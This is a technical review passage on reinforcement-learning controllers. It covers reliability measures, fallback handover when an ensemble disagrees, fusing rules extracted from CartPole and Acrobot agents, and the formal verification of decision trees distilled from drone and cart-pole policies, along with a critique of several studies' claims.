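A surrogate is not the only place to look for a warning, since the neural controller can have a reliability measure of its own. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2023), in *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, train two extra networks beside the controller. The reference and the evaluator start out identical, and the reference never changes. Training pushes the evaluator's output away from the reference's in states that the agent experiences, and back towards it in randomly generated states. With d as the absolute difference between the two outputs,

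reliability = d / (1 + d)

The value is 0 before training and approaches 1 in states the agent has visited often. A difference of 1 gives a reliability of 0.5, and a difference of 9 gives 0.9.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto tried this on a simple task in which an agent pushes a point mass towards a goal at the centre of a square. The square extended 400 units from the centre in each direction, and training episodes began 200 to 300 units from the goal. After training, they started the agent from a grid of positions reaching out to 700 units and mapped the reliability of the states it passed through. Reliability was high within the range of the training starts. The agent reached the goal from every starting position with a reliability above 0.5.

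They also mapped an older measure, random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another that has been randomly initialised. A large prediction error marks an unfamiliar state. The scale of the error depended on the random initial weights, and parts of the map appeared familiar even to an untrained agent.

Because the reliability scale is fixed, it can be used to compare agents. Yoshioka and Hashimoto trained four agents, each starting from a different quadrant, and each was reliable mainly in its own. At every step, they computed all four reliabilities and took the action of the most reliable agent. The combined controller reached the goal from every starting position they tested. A single agent trained on all four quadrants had already done this within the training area, so switching fixed a weakness they had deliberately created by training each agent on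 one quadrant. Switching would be more useful where a single agent can't be trained on every situation.

The reliability measure is based on familiarity, and its formula includes neither the reward nor the agent's success. An agent that practised a bad policy for 20 million steps would also get high reliability in the states it visited. Reliability matches success on the map only because the agent learned the task well. A distance check on a surrogate has the same limitation.

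### Handover in newer tests

The best recent evidence for handing over control when an ensemble disagrees comes from neural networks. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained a controller for a simulated local power network, along with several other neural networks that each predict the distribution of the controller's future return. When their predictions differ too much, a conventional optimisation program takes over.

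Zhang sets the threshold on separate data, using states in which the controller does much worse than a reference policy. A chosen share of these dangerous states is allowed to fall below the threshold and go undetected. On new episodes, allowing 10% triggered the fallback in 75.8% of cases and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost, which measures overloads and voltage violations. Allowing 20% reduced the fallback's share to 61.5% and the cost removed to 88.0%. Choosing the same number of episodes at random would have removed about 76% and 62%, even with a perfect fallback, so the disagreement did identify the worse episodes. But the fallback was running most of the time, and the highest costs kept falling as it took over more, so the learned controller's main advantage is its speed.

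Zhang also compared disagreement with distance and density checks, and all of them recognised unfamiliar episodes about equally well. When given one familiar and one unfamiliar episode, the largest ensemble identified the unfamiliar one 98.6% of the time, and the best density check did so 97.7% of the time. But disagreement was better at predicting harm. Among unfamiliar episodes, its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the correlation was slightly negative for every distance and density check. Episodes far from the training data, such as an unusually sunny day, may still be easy to handle.

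This result may not hold for a distilled forest. Zhang's networks predict returns and are trained to differ from one another. A surrogate forest's trees predict only the teacher's action, so their disagreement contains no information about how much a mistake would reduce the return. A forest trained to predict the teacher's returns would be a closer equivalent to Zhang's networks.

Driving tests have been less favourable. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes some variants of DAgger in which, during training, the expert drives only while a chosen measure is above a threshold. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) plotted one such measure, the variance of an ensemble, in a driving simulator. It gave no warning when the car in front suddenly turned right, and it triggered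 a request for help on a curve that the agent could already handle.

Their alternative learns where the agent needs help. A network is trained to output +1 for the agent's action where it differs clearly from the expert's, and −1 for the expert's own action. It also learns to anticipate differences a few steps ahead. With the same amount of expert help, agents trained this way completed 82% of test drives, compared with 60% for the ensemble rule and 84% for the expert. The agents drove these tests alone, so the figures show which rule collects better training data, not which is safer in operation. The method suits a distilled forest well because an engineer can query the teacher in as many states as needed and train a model to predict where the forest's action will differ from the teacher's.

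Even an accurate warning can make driving worse if the fallback is poor. In *Centaur* (2025), a cautious fallback trajectory lowered the driving score whichever uncertainty measure triggered it. The measure that identified the most failures, 62.8% of them, triggered the fallback most often and led to a lower score than a less sensitive measure did. Suppose a rule flags 100 moments and the controller would have failed in 10 of them. Handing over helps only if the fallback does less total harm across the 100 moments than the controller would have done in those 10.

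The warning must also come early enough to act on. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) studied handover in the other direction, from a human driver to a robot, triggered when predicted risk passed a threshold. Its method failed in 7% of simulated runs, mostly because the risk passed the threshold only after the car had entered a sharp bend too badly to recover. At 60 miles per hour, Fogla and colleagues' car covers 27 metres a second, so a person who needs two seconds to take the wheel would get control 54 metres after the trees began to disagree.

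A surrogate can avoid that delay by handing over to its own teacher, if the teacher is fast enough to run alongside it. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) does this with a tree distilled from a large language model that acts as a supervisor. The tree acts on a rule only after the teacher has confirmed it in more than one episode; otherwise, the teacher decides. Requiring more than one episode is a sensible precaution because consecutive states are so alike. If a rule is repeatedly contradicted, the tree stops using it and always hands those cases to the teacher.

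Handing control to the teacher protects against the forest's copying errors, but not against the teacher's own mistakes. Dey and colleagues point out that neural networks also become overconfident far from their training data. If a skid puts the car in a state unlike any that the forest or its teacher was trained on, the handover replaces one extrapolation with another. A fallback for such states has to rely on something other than the same training data, such as a physical model or a human driver.

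## CartPole and Acrobot: rules admitted only above a confidence threshold

A handover rule with a cautious-looking threshold can end up handing over every decision. In a September 2026 study, Hung Ming Liu extracted if-then rules from trained agents, kept those above a minimum confidence, and combined the rules of eight agents into one policy. At a threshold of 0.90, the rules covered none of the test decisions. Liu also used confidence to choose between conflicting rules. On one of the two tasks, choosing the most confident rule worked much worse than choosing one at random.

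### From states to rules

The tasks were cart-pole and Acrobot. In Acrobot, two links hang from a fixed point, and a motor at the joint between them can turn either way or stay off. According to Farama Foundation's *Acrobot*, the goal is to swing the free end above a set height. Each state consists of six numbers. The agent loses one point per step until the free end reaches that height, and the episode stops after 500 steps, so a score of −500 means the agent never succeeded. A good score is about −100.

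For each task, Liu used REINFORCE to train eight agents that differed only in their random seed, each for 300 episodes. REINFORCE makes an action more likely if a high return followed it. During training, the agents sampled their actions from their networks' probabilities.

Liu then divided each state variable into four bins, with boundaries chosen so that a random policy would visit the bins about equally often. This gives 4⁴ = 256 cells for cart-pole and 4⁶ = 4,096 for Acrobot. All eight agents share the same grid. Each cell works like a leaf of a tree whose splits were fixed in advance, without using any agent's actions.

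Let N(c) be the number of recorded steps that an agent spent in cell c, and N(c, a) the number in which it took action a. The rule for the cell proposes the most common action, a*, and has two scores:

support = N(c, a*)

confidence = N(c, a*) / N(c)

In the main experiments, Liu admitted a rule if its support was at least 8 and its confidence at least 0.70. A rule's support counts only the steps that back its action, whereas a leaf's support counts all its examples.

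The combined policy, which Liu calls the fused policy, chooses an action as follows:

1. Find the cell that contains the current state.
2. Collect the admitted rules for that cell from all eight agents.
3. If there are none, the state is a blind spot. Average the eight networks' raw scores for each action and take the action with the highest average.
4. If all the rules propose the same action, take it.
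5. If they disagree, follow the rule with the highest confidence. Break ties by support, then by average immediate reward, then by the order of the agents.

The reward tie-break is almost useless here, since every step earns +1 in cart-pole and nearly every step earns −1 in Acrobot.

Suppose the cart is at position 0.10 with velocity −0.20, and the pole leans 0.03 radians to the right and is falling further right at 0.40 radians per second. With invented bin boundaries, these values fall in the third, second, third and fourth bins. Five agents have visited this cell:

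| Agent | Steps in the cell | Most common action | Support | Confidence | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | right | 190 | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 60 | right | 45 | 0.75 | yes |
| C | 12 | left | 12 | 1.00 | yes |
| D | 200 | right | 120 | 0.60 | no, confidence too low |
| E | 7 | right | 7 | 1.00 | no, support too low |

The fused policy follows agent C and pushes left, although the pole is falling to the right and agent A has far more evidence for pushing right. Laplace smoothing would reverse the decision, because it scores C's rule at 13/14 = 0.93 and A's rule at 191/202 = 0.95. A minimum support of 8 removes the smallest cells, but the remaining small cells can still outrank large ones.

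Ranking rules by confidence and then by support goes back to *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1998; a different Liu). Its algorithm, CBA, also uses a default answer when no rule applies. On 26 standard datasets, its average error was 15.6% to 15.8%, compared with 16.7% for rules from C4.5. But CBA learns all its rules from one dataset and drops any that don't reduce errors on it. The fused policy has no such check, and its rules come from eight agents with separate records, so a confidence of 0.95 from one agent may not be comparable with 0.80 from another.

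### What happened at 0.90

Liu's stricter setting required a confidence of 0.90. It admitted so few rules that every test decision fell in a blind spot, and the fallback made all of them. Liu describes the result as the fallback in disguise. An invented set of rules from one agent shows how this can happen without any single step looking unreasonable:

| Cell | Steps backing the rule | Confidence | Share of test steps | At 0.70 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 |
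|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 of 500 | 0.84 | 35% | admitted | admitted | – |
| 2 | 234 of 300 | 0.78 | 30% | admitted | – | – |
| 3 | 146 of 200 | 0.73 | 20% | admitted | – | – |
| 4 | 44 of 50 | 0.88 | 8% | admitted | admitted | – |
| 5 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 6% | – | – | – |
| 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1% | – | – | – |
| **Coverage** | | | | **93%** | **43%** | **0%** |

Only cell 6 has a confidence above 0.90, and its support is too low. The confidence and support requirements work against each other because small cells reach high confidence most easily.

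Liu's rules probably had low confidence because of how Liu labelled the states. The labels were sampled actions, as in the power-grid study, so an agent that favours an action with probability 0.8 produces a confidence of about 0.8, however consistent its preference is. The labels also came from the whole of training. Suppose an agent visits a cell 100 times early on, pushing right half the time, and 100 times later, pushing right 95% of the time. The rule's confidence is (50 + 95)/200 = 0.725, so it passes at a threshold of 0.70 and fails at 0.90, even though the finished agent may push right every time if it always takes its top action.

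A threshold of 0.9 is not too strict in itself, since Tappler and colleagues also used 90% and still found useful rules. Their algorithm adds conditions to a rule until it fits, whereas Liu's cells can't be refined because their edges are fixed. Tappler and colleagues also copied Q-learning agents, which normally take the highest-valued action once trained.

After the collapse, Liu lowered the threshold to 0.70 and kept it there. Liu tried only the earlier threshold and this one, and calls the choice exploratory. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* describes a more systematic way to choose a threshold.

 

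The 2025 paper starts from a target coverage and estimates the threshold that achieves it. For the invented rules, a target of 70% gives a threshold of 0.78, which admits cells 1, 2 and 4 and covers 73% of the steps.

An engineer could also plot agreement against coverage for every possible threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best possible one, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the rules match the agent in 80% of states, a perfect ranking would give 100% agreement up to 80% coverage, and 0.80/0.90 = 89% agreement at 90% coverage. Real rankings fall short, partly because some wrong answers have high confidence.

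Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibration does little to close the gap if it only rescales confidences, because their order stays the same. Likewise, applying one increasing function to all the rules' confidences doesn't change which rule wins any of Liu's disputes. Laplace smoothing can change the winner because it also depends on each rule's support. Recalibrating each agent's rules separately on fresh states can change it too.

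### Coverage along a policy's own path

At a confidence threshold of 0.70, the fused policy had a rule for 98.3% of its steps in cart-pole and 95.7% in Acrobot. These figures count only the states that the fused policy visited. An Acrobot controller that never swings up may spend whole episodes in a few familiar states near the bottom, so it can have nearly complete coverage without any rules for the rest of the swing.

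Liu therefore also measured coverage against all cells for which at least one agent has a rule, a list that does not depend on which cells the policy visits. The list has 193 cells in cart-pole and 608 in Acrobot. On average, a single agent has rules for 59.7% of the cart-pole cells and 34.8% of the Acrobot cells.

Together, the eight agents have rules for 75.4% of all grid cells in CartPole but only 14.8% in Acrobot. The Acrobot figure probably understates their coverage, because the state includes both the sine and the cosine of each angle, and some cells combine values that cannot occur together.

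In another of Liu's experiments, coverage rose while the rules became less faithful. Liu made each agent follow its rules during training whenever one applied. Average coverage in test episodes rose from 47.7% to 76.1%, while the network's agreement with the rules in covered states fell from 88.7% to 67.6%. Both changes occurred in all eight cart-pole agents. Liu measured each version of an agent on the states it visited itself, so the two agreement figures come from different states.

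The actions a rule forced were counted as evidence for that rule. Suppose an agent pushed right in 70 of 100 steps in a cell, just enough for a rule. If the rule then forces it to push right on the next 200 visits, the count becomes 270 of 300 and the confidence rises to 0.90, although the forced steps show nothing new about what the agent prefers. In Liu's runs, forced actions made up 68% of the observations behind the final rules, and no rule was ever withdrawn.

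The network also learned nothing from forced steps, which made up between 37% and 74% of training steps. REINFORCE adjusts the network through the logarithm of the probability of the action taken, and a forced action has probability 1, so the logarithm is always 0. The unconstrained agents averaged 327.0 in testing. The constrained agents averaged 271.6 with their rules switched on and 225.1 without them, though three of the eight did better with the constraint than without it.

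### Shared rules, different actions

Two agents with similar rules might be expected to behave alike. Liu measured the similarity of two sets of rules by their Jaccard overlap:

overlap = rules in both sets / rules in either set

A rule counts as shared only if both the cell and the action match. The average overlap in cart-pole was 0.56. Liu examined one pair of agents in more detail. They shared 77 of about 133 rules, an overlap of 0.58, and never proposed different actions for the same cell.

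Liu then collected 5,000 new states from each of these two agents and compared both networks' top actions in all 10,000. The networks agreed in 51.4% of the states, close to the 50% expected if each chose between the two possible actions at random.

The action counts explain the figure. In the states the weaker agent visited, the stronger agent chose to push left 4,994 times out of 5,000, while the weaker agent split its choices almost evenly. In the states the stronger agent visited, the weaker agent chose to push right every time, while the stronger agent split its choices evenly. A controller that balances a pole keeps crossing the boundary where it switches from one push to the other. Each agent apparently hovered around its own boundary, in states that were almost all on one side of the other agent's boundary.

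Four bins per variable are too coarse to show this. Both agents' decision boundaries can run through the same cell, and each rule records only the action its own agent took most often in the states it visited there. The confidence threshold makes this worse by removing the cells where an agent switched actions most often, since their confidence is close to 0.5. The overlap therefore leaves out many of the states where a balancing agent spends its time.

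Liu tested behaviour for only this one pair, so 51.4% may not be typical of the other 27. One pair is still enough to show that overlap can't replace a direct comparison of actions. Conversely, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found policies that visit the same states and take the same actions but rely on different features internally.

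### A gain of 42 points and a deficit of 294

Liu's main cart-pole result is that the fused policy beat a single agent by 42.31 points, with a 95% interval from 24.0 to 61.9. The comparison agent was the one with the highest average return during training. All the policies below played the same 100 episodes, in which 500 is the maximum:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Worst agent | 131.1 |
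| Agent with the best training return | 163.7 |
| Fused rules | 206.0 |
| Average of the eight agents | 330.9 |
| Best agents (four tied) | 500.0 |
| Average of the eight networks' scores | 500.0 |

The fused policy scored 294.04 points below the best agents. Judging from the published average and median, five of the eight agents outscored it. Training return was evidently a poor way to pick the comparison agent, perhaps because the agents sampled their actions in training but took their top action in the test.

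Liu reports both figures and calls the gain exploratory. The interval covers variation between episodes but not variation between agents, which eight agents are too few to measure. Liu also chose the comparison agent after the fact, and chose the threshold and the way of settling disputes after seeing earlier versions fail.

The low score is more likely due to the grid than to conflicting or missing rules. Rules disagreed on only 75 of the 20,596 steps, and only 356 steps had no rule at all, which is too few to explain the score. A small set of rules can balance a pole, as Bastani and colleagues' three-node tree did, but its thresholds have to be in the right places. Liu's bin boundaries depend on which states a random policy visits, not on where a good controller switches actions.

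The fallback in Liu's formula is the average of the eight networks' scores, which balanced the pole perfectly in every episode. If the 0.90 version used the same fallback, the policy worked better without any usable rules, and it collapsed at 0.90 because lowering the threshold let rules replace nearly all the fallback's decisions with worse ones.

Liu favors the rules because they can be inspected. At every step, the fused policy records which agent's rule it followed, whether other rules disagreed and whether it had to fall back. Liu says that disagreement cannot be seen in the averaged networks, but an engineer could easily compare the top actions of the eight networks at each step, just as one can compare the trees of a forest. The rules do add a readable condition for each decision, but using them reduced the cart-pole score by more than half.

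### Why random choice beat confidence on Acrobot

In CartPole the agents' rules almost never conflicted, so the ranking hardly mattered. In Acrobot they conflicted in 89.2% of steps, and the average overlap between agents was only 0.10. The fused policy's score therefore depended mainly on how it resolved these conflicts.

All eight agents scored −500 when they took their top action at every step. They had still learned something, because when they sampled their actions instead, the best averaged −332.1, and averaging the networks' action scores and then sampling gave −229.3. Suppose an agent near the bottom of the swing turns the motor left with probability 0.40, right with 0.35 and leaves it off with 0.25. Sampling sometimes lets it build up a swing, but always taking the top action turns the motor left every time it is in that state, so it may never get away from the bottom.

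Practitioners often train a policy that samples its actions, then deploy it without the randomness. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) analyses this practice for policies that add random noise to a continuous action. Training with a lot of noise optimises something quite different from the deployed policy, but learning with very little noise is slow and can get stuck. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to tasks with constraints and works out how much training one such algorithm needs before its noise can safely be switched off. Neither guarantee covers Liu's agents, because they trained for only 300 episodes and chose among three fixed actions.

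Liu first built the rules from the sampled training actions, then built them again after relabelling the same recorded states with each agent's top action. The table shows the average return with each set of rules:

| How the fused policy settled disputes | Rules from sampled actions | Rules from top actions |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident rule | −443.4 | −141.8 |
| Random rule | −187.0 | −234.3 |

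With the sampled labels, picking a rule at random was better by 256 points. Five repetitions with different random numbers scored between −206.2 and −194.1, so the gain did not depend on one lucky run. Random movement alone does not explain it either, because choosing among the three actions at random, without the rules, scored −498.7. Ranking the rules by support, or leaving disputes to the averaged networks, scored −500. Tappler and colleagues also leave disputes to the network's action values, but this helps only if the network can do the task.

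Relabelling raised the score of the most confident rule by 301.6 points and put it ahead of random choice. Coverage and the conflict rate barely changed, so the improvement must come from the rules' actions and their confidence. Liu concludes that the original failure occurred because the rules were induced from sampled actions, but the fused policy used them as fixed choices.

Such a mismatch could do harm if, for example, one agent leaves the motor off with probability 0.95 while two better agents turn it right with probability 0.75. With sampled labels, the first agent's rule is chosen in every conflict, whereas a random choice would select it only a third of the time. After relabelling, all three rules could have a confidence close to 1.00, so the first agent's rule would no longer be chosen automatically.

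An early check on 200 states fits this explanation. The fused policy left the motor off in 129 of them, turned it one way in 71 and never turned it the other way, although each of the three actions was the best first move in at least 46 states. It chose the best first move 22.5% of the time, less than the 26.7% expected by chance given how often each action occurred. Liu warns that this check estimated the best move by letting only two of the agents finish the episode, so it may not apply to the full policy. When all eight agents finished the episode, every first move led to a return of −500.

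Relabelling may also have changed more than the sampling. The original labels included actions from early in training, before the agents had learned much, and relabelling would have removed these too if the new labels all came from the finished agents. Sampling new labels from the finished agents would separate the two effects. It would also help to know why relabelling did not also work on cart-pole, where it lowered the fused policy's score slightly, from 206.0 to 191.4.

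Even with consistent labels, confidence does not measure return, which is what matters when agents disagree about an action. Liu also tried choosing actions by return, estimating each agent's Q-values from recorded steps and taking the action with the highest estimate. The resulting policy scored 9.3 in cart-pole and −499.6 in Acrobot. The estimates hardly varied from state to state, so the policy had almost no basis for choosing an action. Whether accurate Q-values would resolve disagreements better than confidence remains untested.

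## Multi-agent teams: what a proof about the tree says about the network

Leaf confidence is estimated from a sample of states, whereas a proof covers every state in a stated set. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal distilled trees from the policy networks of a team of simulated drones that had learned to send each other messages. They verified the trees and concluded that the safety results also hold for the networks, but that conclusion depends on simulation.

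### From five networks to five trees

The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within a distance of 8. The main experiments used five drones. The teachers are recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) identifies recurrent policies and multi-agent teams as the two settings where current verification methods are most clearly limited, and this study involves both.

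For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs over 1,000 episodes and fitted a tree with CART. Trees that used the drone's 14 raw observations had a fidelity of 78.2%. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, fidelity rose to 97.9% on 20,000 held-out pairs. Each of these trees had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 leaves.

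Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that works through every state a finite system can reach and calculates the probability of an event. The translation uses only whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid.

At each leaf, the modelled drone takes the leaf's action with a probability equal to the leaf's confidence, which is the share of held-out examples there that have that action. Otherwise, it picks one of the other four actions at random. These random moves represent the states where the network and the tree disagree. Confidence averaged 0.94 across leaves, which is lower than the fidelity, presumably because this average counts a rarely visited leaf as much as a common one.

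With 20,000 pairs spread over 1,800 leaves, each share is based on about 11 examples on average. The network's disagreements with the tree also aren't random. Suppose a leaf covers states with another drone just to the right, and the network moves right in 6% of them. The model divides that 6% evenly among four actions, so it gives the dangerous move a probability of only 1.5%. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their model overestimates the risk of collision, but they found that the shares hardly affected the results. Setting every share to 1 lowered the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%.

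A joint model of five drones would be too large, so they checked two drones at a time and added up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

The sum has 10 pairs for five drones and 21 for seven. The inequality always holds, but the probabilities in it depend on how the other drones behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from another 1,000 recorded episodes. They allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs. That alone exceeds their 1% limit, although they say the total would still be well below it. The allowance is probably too large, because 0.08 points was how much the whole team's figure changed when they halved the recordings. In any case, the 0.3% is an estimate and not a proved upper limit.

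### What the team concluded about the networks

Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties: five about safety, six about making progress on the mission and seven about cooperation. They report that the trees met 16, including all five safety properties. They also ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether the results carried over:

| Property | Required | Trees | Networks, simulated |
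|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The count of 16 looks too high. Another property requires the team to capture at least three targets in 70% of episodes. There are only three targets, and both properties allow 200 steps, so capturing at least three is the same event as capturing all of them. If the probability of that event is 43.8%, the trees fail both properties, but the paper lists only one as failed.

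Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the safety properties transfer to the networks with a deviation of at most 0.6 percentage points. The simulation supports this, but it also makes the trees unnecessary for checking the 1% collision limit, because it measured the networks' own collision rate at 0.2% ± 0.09 percentage points. Verifying the trees is more useful for failures too rare to appear in 10,000 episodes, but simulation can't confirm that those results transfer to the networks.

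### Pushing sets of states through the splits

Real drones move continuously, and a grid leaves out what happens between steps. Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole proof also used discrete time steps. A controller that reads its sensors every 0.02 seconds holds its action between readings, and the system could leave the safe region and return before the next one.

In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, published the first algorithm that deals with this directly. It follows whole sets of states instead of single runs:

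1. Start with the set of all allowed starting states.
2. Push the set down the tree. If it lies entirely on one side of a split, it takes that branch. If it lies across the threshold, cut it in two and send each piece down its own branch.
3. Each piece ends in a leaf with one action. Compute an enclosure, a region that contains every state the system could pass through under that action before the next reading.
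4. If an enclosure touches the unsafe region, there is no proof. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the states possible at the next reading.

Their cart-pole tree pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 radians or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise pushes right. Suppose both variables start between −0.05 and 0.05. The first test splits this set at an angle of −0.014, and the tree pushes left for states at or below the split. The second test doesn't split the remaining states, because their angular velocities are all above −0.201, so the tree pushes right for all of them.

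The enclosures are usually somewhat larger than the true sets of reachable states, and every cut can add to the excess. If they stay clear of the unsafe region, the system is certainly safe, but if they touch it, the system may still be safe. The number of pieces can also grow very quickly. A tree with three leaves could triple it at each reading, giving about 847 billion pieces after 25 readings. In practice, most sets reach only one leaf and so are not split.

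When the new sets all fall inside earlier ones, no further states can appear, so the proof holds for unlimited time. Schilling and colleagues used this to prove that their tree keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of upright forever. The sets that stopped growing describe only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cart, which could still run off the end of its track.

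They also proved that a mountain car reaches the top within 132 steps, that an Acrobot swings up from a small set of starting states, and that a quadrotor controlled by a 177-node tree reaches its goal without leaving a safety corridor. They could not verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down. Other researchers had already verified the quadrotor's original network directly, in 16 parts that took 10 to 59 minutes each, so its safety did not depend on the tree.

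No algorithm can settle the question for every tree-controlled system over unlimited time. Schilling and colleagues proved this by building a tree that runs a computer program. The program has two counters, and each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps to another instruction if a counter is zero, or stops. The system's state consists of the two counters and the number of the current instruction, and each action adds fixed amounts to these three numbers. The tree's upper splits find the current instruction. For "add one to the first counter", the leaf's action is (+1, 0, +1), which raises the counter and moves on to the next instruction. The system reaches the stop instruction exactly when the program halts, and a classic result shows that no algorithm can predict this for every such program.

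With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes solvable but is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. Neither result rules out proofs for particular trees.

### From the tree's run to the network's

Start a tree and its network from the same state. For as long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same states, and whatever someone has proved about the tree's run is true of the network's run too. Now let e be the average rate at which they disagree over T steps when the tree is in control. The chance of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is Te. Therefore

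P(network follows the proved behaviour for T steps) ≥ 1 − Te

For T = 100 and e = 0.001, the network follows the proved behaviour with probability at least 0.90. For e = 0.01, the lower bound is 0, so it guarantees nothing, even though the tree matches the network in 99% of states.

Farooq and Iqbal give the same bound in another form: the network's probability of failure is at most the tree's plus Te. With their disagreement rate of 0.021 and 200 steps, Te is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so they call the bound vacuous and rely on simulation. The bound is even weaker for a team, because one drone's disagreement is enough to separate the two runs. With five drones, the added term is 5 × 200 × 0.021 = 21. A guarantee of 0.90 for the whole team would require a disagreement rate of 0.0001 per drone, about 1/200 of the measured rate.

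The bound is accurate about how often the runs separate, but pessimistic in counting every separation as a failure. If disagreements were independent, a single drone's tree and network would agree for all 200 steps in only 0.979²⁰⁰ = 1.4% of episodes. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of disagreements occurred with another drone within two cells. Even if the others were all harmless, Te would be 0.07 × 4.2 = 0.29 per drone, still far above a 1% limit. Some of them may also cause harm, since a different move in open space can lead to a near miss later.

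The argument also has conditions:

- The rate e must come from the same starting states, the same environment and the same length of run as the proof.
- Both controllers must be deterministic. If the network samples its actions, every sampled action that differs from the tree's counts as a disagreement.
- A recurrent network's memory is part of the state, and must start the same way each time.

Fidelity on the teacher's states is a different quantity from e. Suppose that in 1% of 100-step episodes, the tree disagrees with the network at the first step. If the tree is in control, it drifts into unfamiliar states and disagrees at every later step. If the network is in control, it stays in familiar states and the tree agrees from then on. The disagreement rate is 0.01 on the tree's states but 0.0001 on the network's.

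The lower figure can still replace e in the formula. The two policies act identically until they first disagree, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever one is in control. Foster and colleagues use this symmetry in their analysis of behaviour cloning. In the example, the chance of a disagreement is 1%, so the network follows the tree's proved behaviour in 99% of runs. The formula gives exactly 99% with the rate from the network's runs, but 0 with the rate from the tree's runs.

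This works only if the rate is an average over complete runs that meet the conditions above. Fidelity on a grid of states, or on the heavily loaded states that Dmitruka and Freivalds selected for the power grid, can't replace that average. Farooq and Iqbal don't say how they drew their 20,000 pairs. A low rate on the network's states also doesn't show how the tree behaves after a disagreement, which matters if the tree will take over.

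Counting the runs that contain no disagreement is simpler. In *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues measure the number of steps before the first disagreement and prove that its average is the same whichever policy is in control. They point out that earlier work, including VIPER, verified the tree without considering whether it behaved like the network. On cart-pole, trees from DAgger and VIPER disagreed with the network much more often than trees from plain behaviour cloning, with peaks in the first 20 steps.

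This reverses the usual advice about DAgger. Recovery examples help a tree that will replace the network, but they use up splits on states that arise only after the tree and the network have diverged. Abdelzad and colleagues instead trained on each of the network's runs only up to the first disagreement, and extended the runs as the tree improved. On cart-pole, MountainCar and Pong, these trees generally agreed with the network for longer than cloned trees trained on the same amount of data.

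### Letting the network act only where the tree agrees

An engineer could try to close the gap with a gate that compares the two actions before anything moves:

action = π(s) if π(s) = f(s), otherwise f(s)

The proof now applies in full, however often the tree and the network disagree. But the action is f(s) whether or not they agree, so the engineer could disconnect the network without changing the system's behavior.

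If a drone falls back on something other than the tree's action when its network and tree disagree, the network has some influence, but the proof no longer applies. Suppose the drone hovers instead. The proof assumed that every drone follows its tree, so it doesn't rule out a teammate flying into the hovering drone. If each of five drones' networks agrees with its tree 97.9% of the time, independently of the others, at least one disagrees in about 10% of steps. The proof would have to include the fallback or permit several actions in each state, as shields do.

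The tree can still help engineers audit the network. When verification finds a failure in the tree, an engineer can start the network from the same state and see whether it fails too. In Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong, the network did not fail. Farooq and Iqbal also suggest extracting small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves, which are much easier to read than 1,800 leaves. Both methods help engineers choose where to test the network, but an audit that finds no failures doesn't show that the network is safe.

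The tree could also run alongside the network and trigger a warning when the two choose different actions. Up to the first warning, the proof covers everything the network has done. At the measured rate, however, five drones would produce about 21 warnings in a 200-step episode. Keeping only the warnings where another drone is within two cells would reduce this to about 1.5, but that filter relies on an unproven judgement about which disagreements matter. If the tree takes over only after the network has acted, the proof applies again only if the tree has been verified from a set of states that includes the new one.

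The most convincing reply is to deploy the tree instead of the network. Their agreement then no longer matters, though the tree may perform worse. For the drones, the chance of capturing all three targets fell by about 4 percentage points, but on the power grid the tree outperformed the network.

The tree does then need its own proof, because good scores can hide failures. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tried to verify 21 cart-pole trees extracted with VIPER. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found actual failing episodes for 20 of the trees. One of these trees averaged at least 490 points out of 500 and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of catching a failure. A ten-step proof like the one by Bastani and colleagues would not have caught it either, since the tree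 passed that check.

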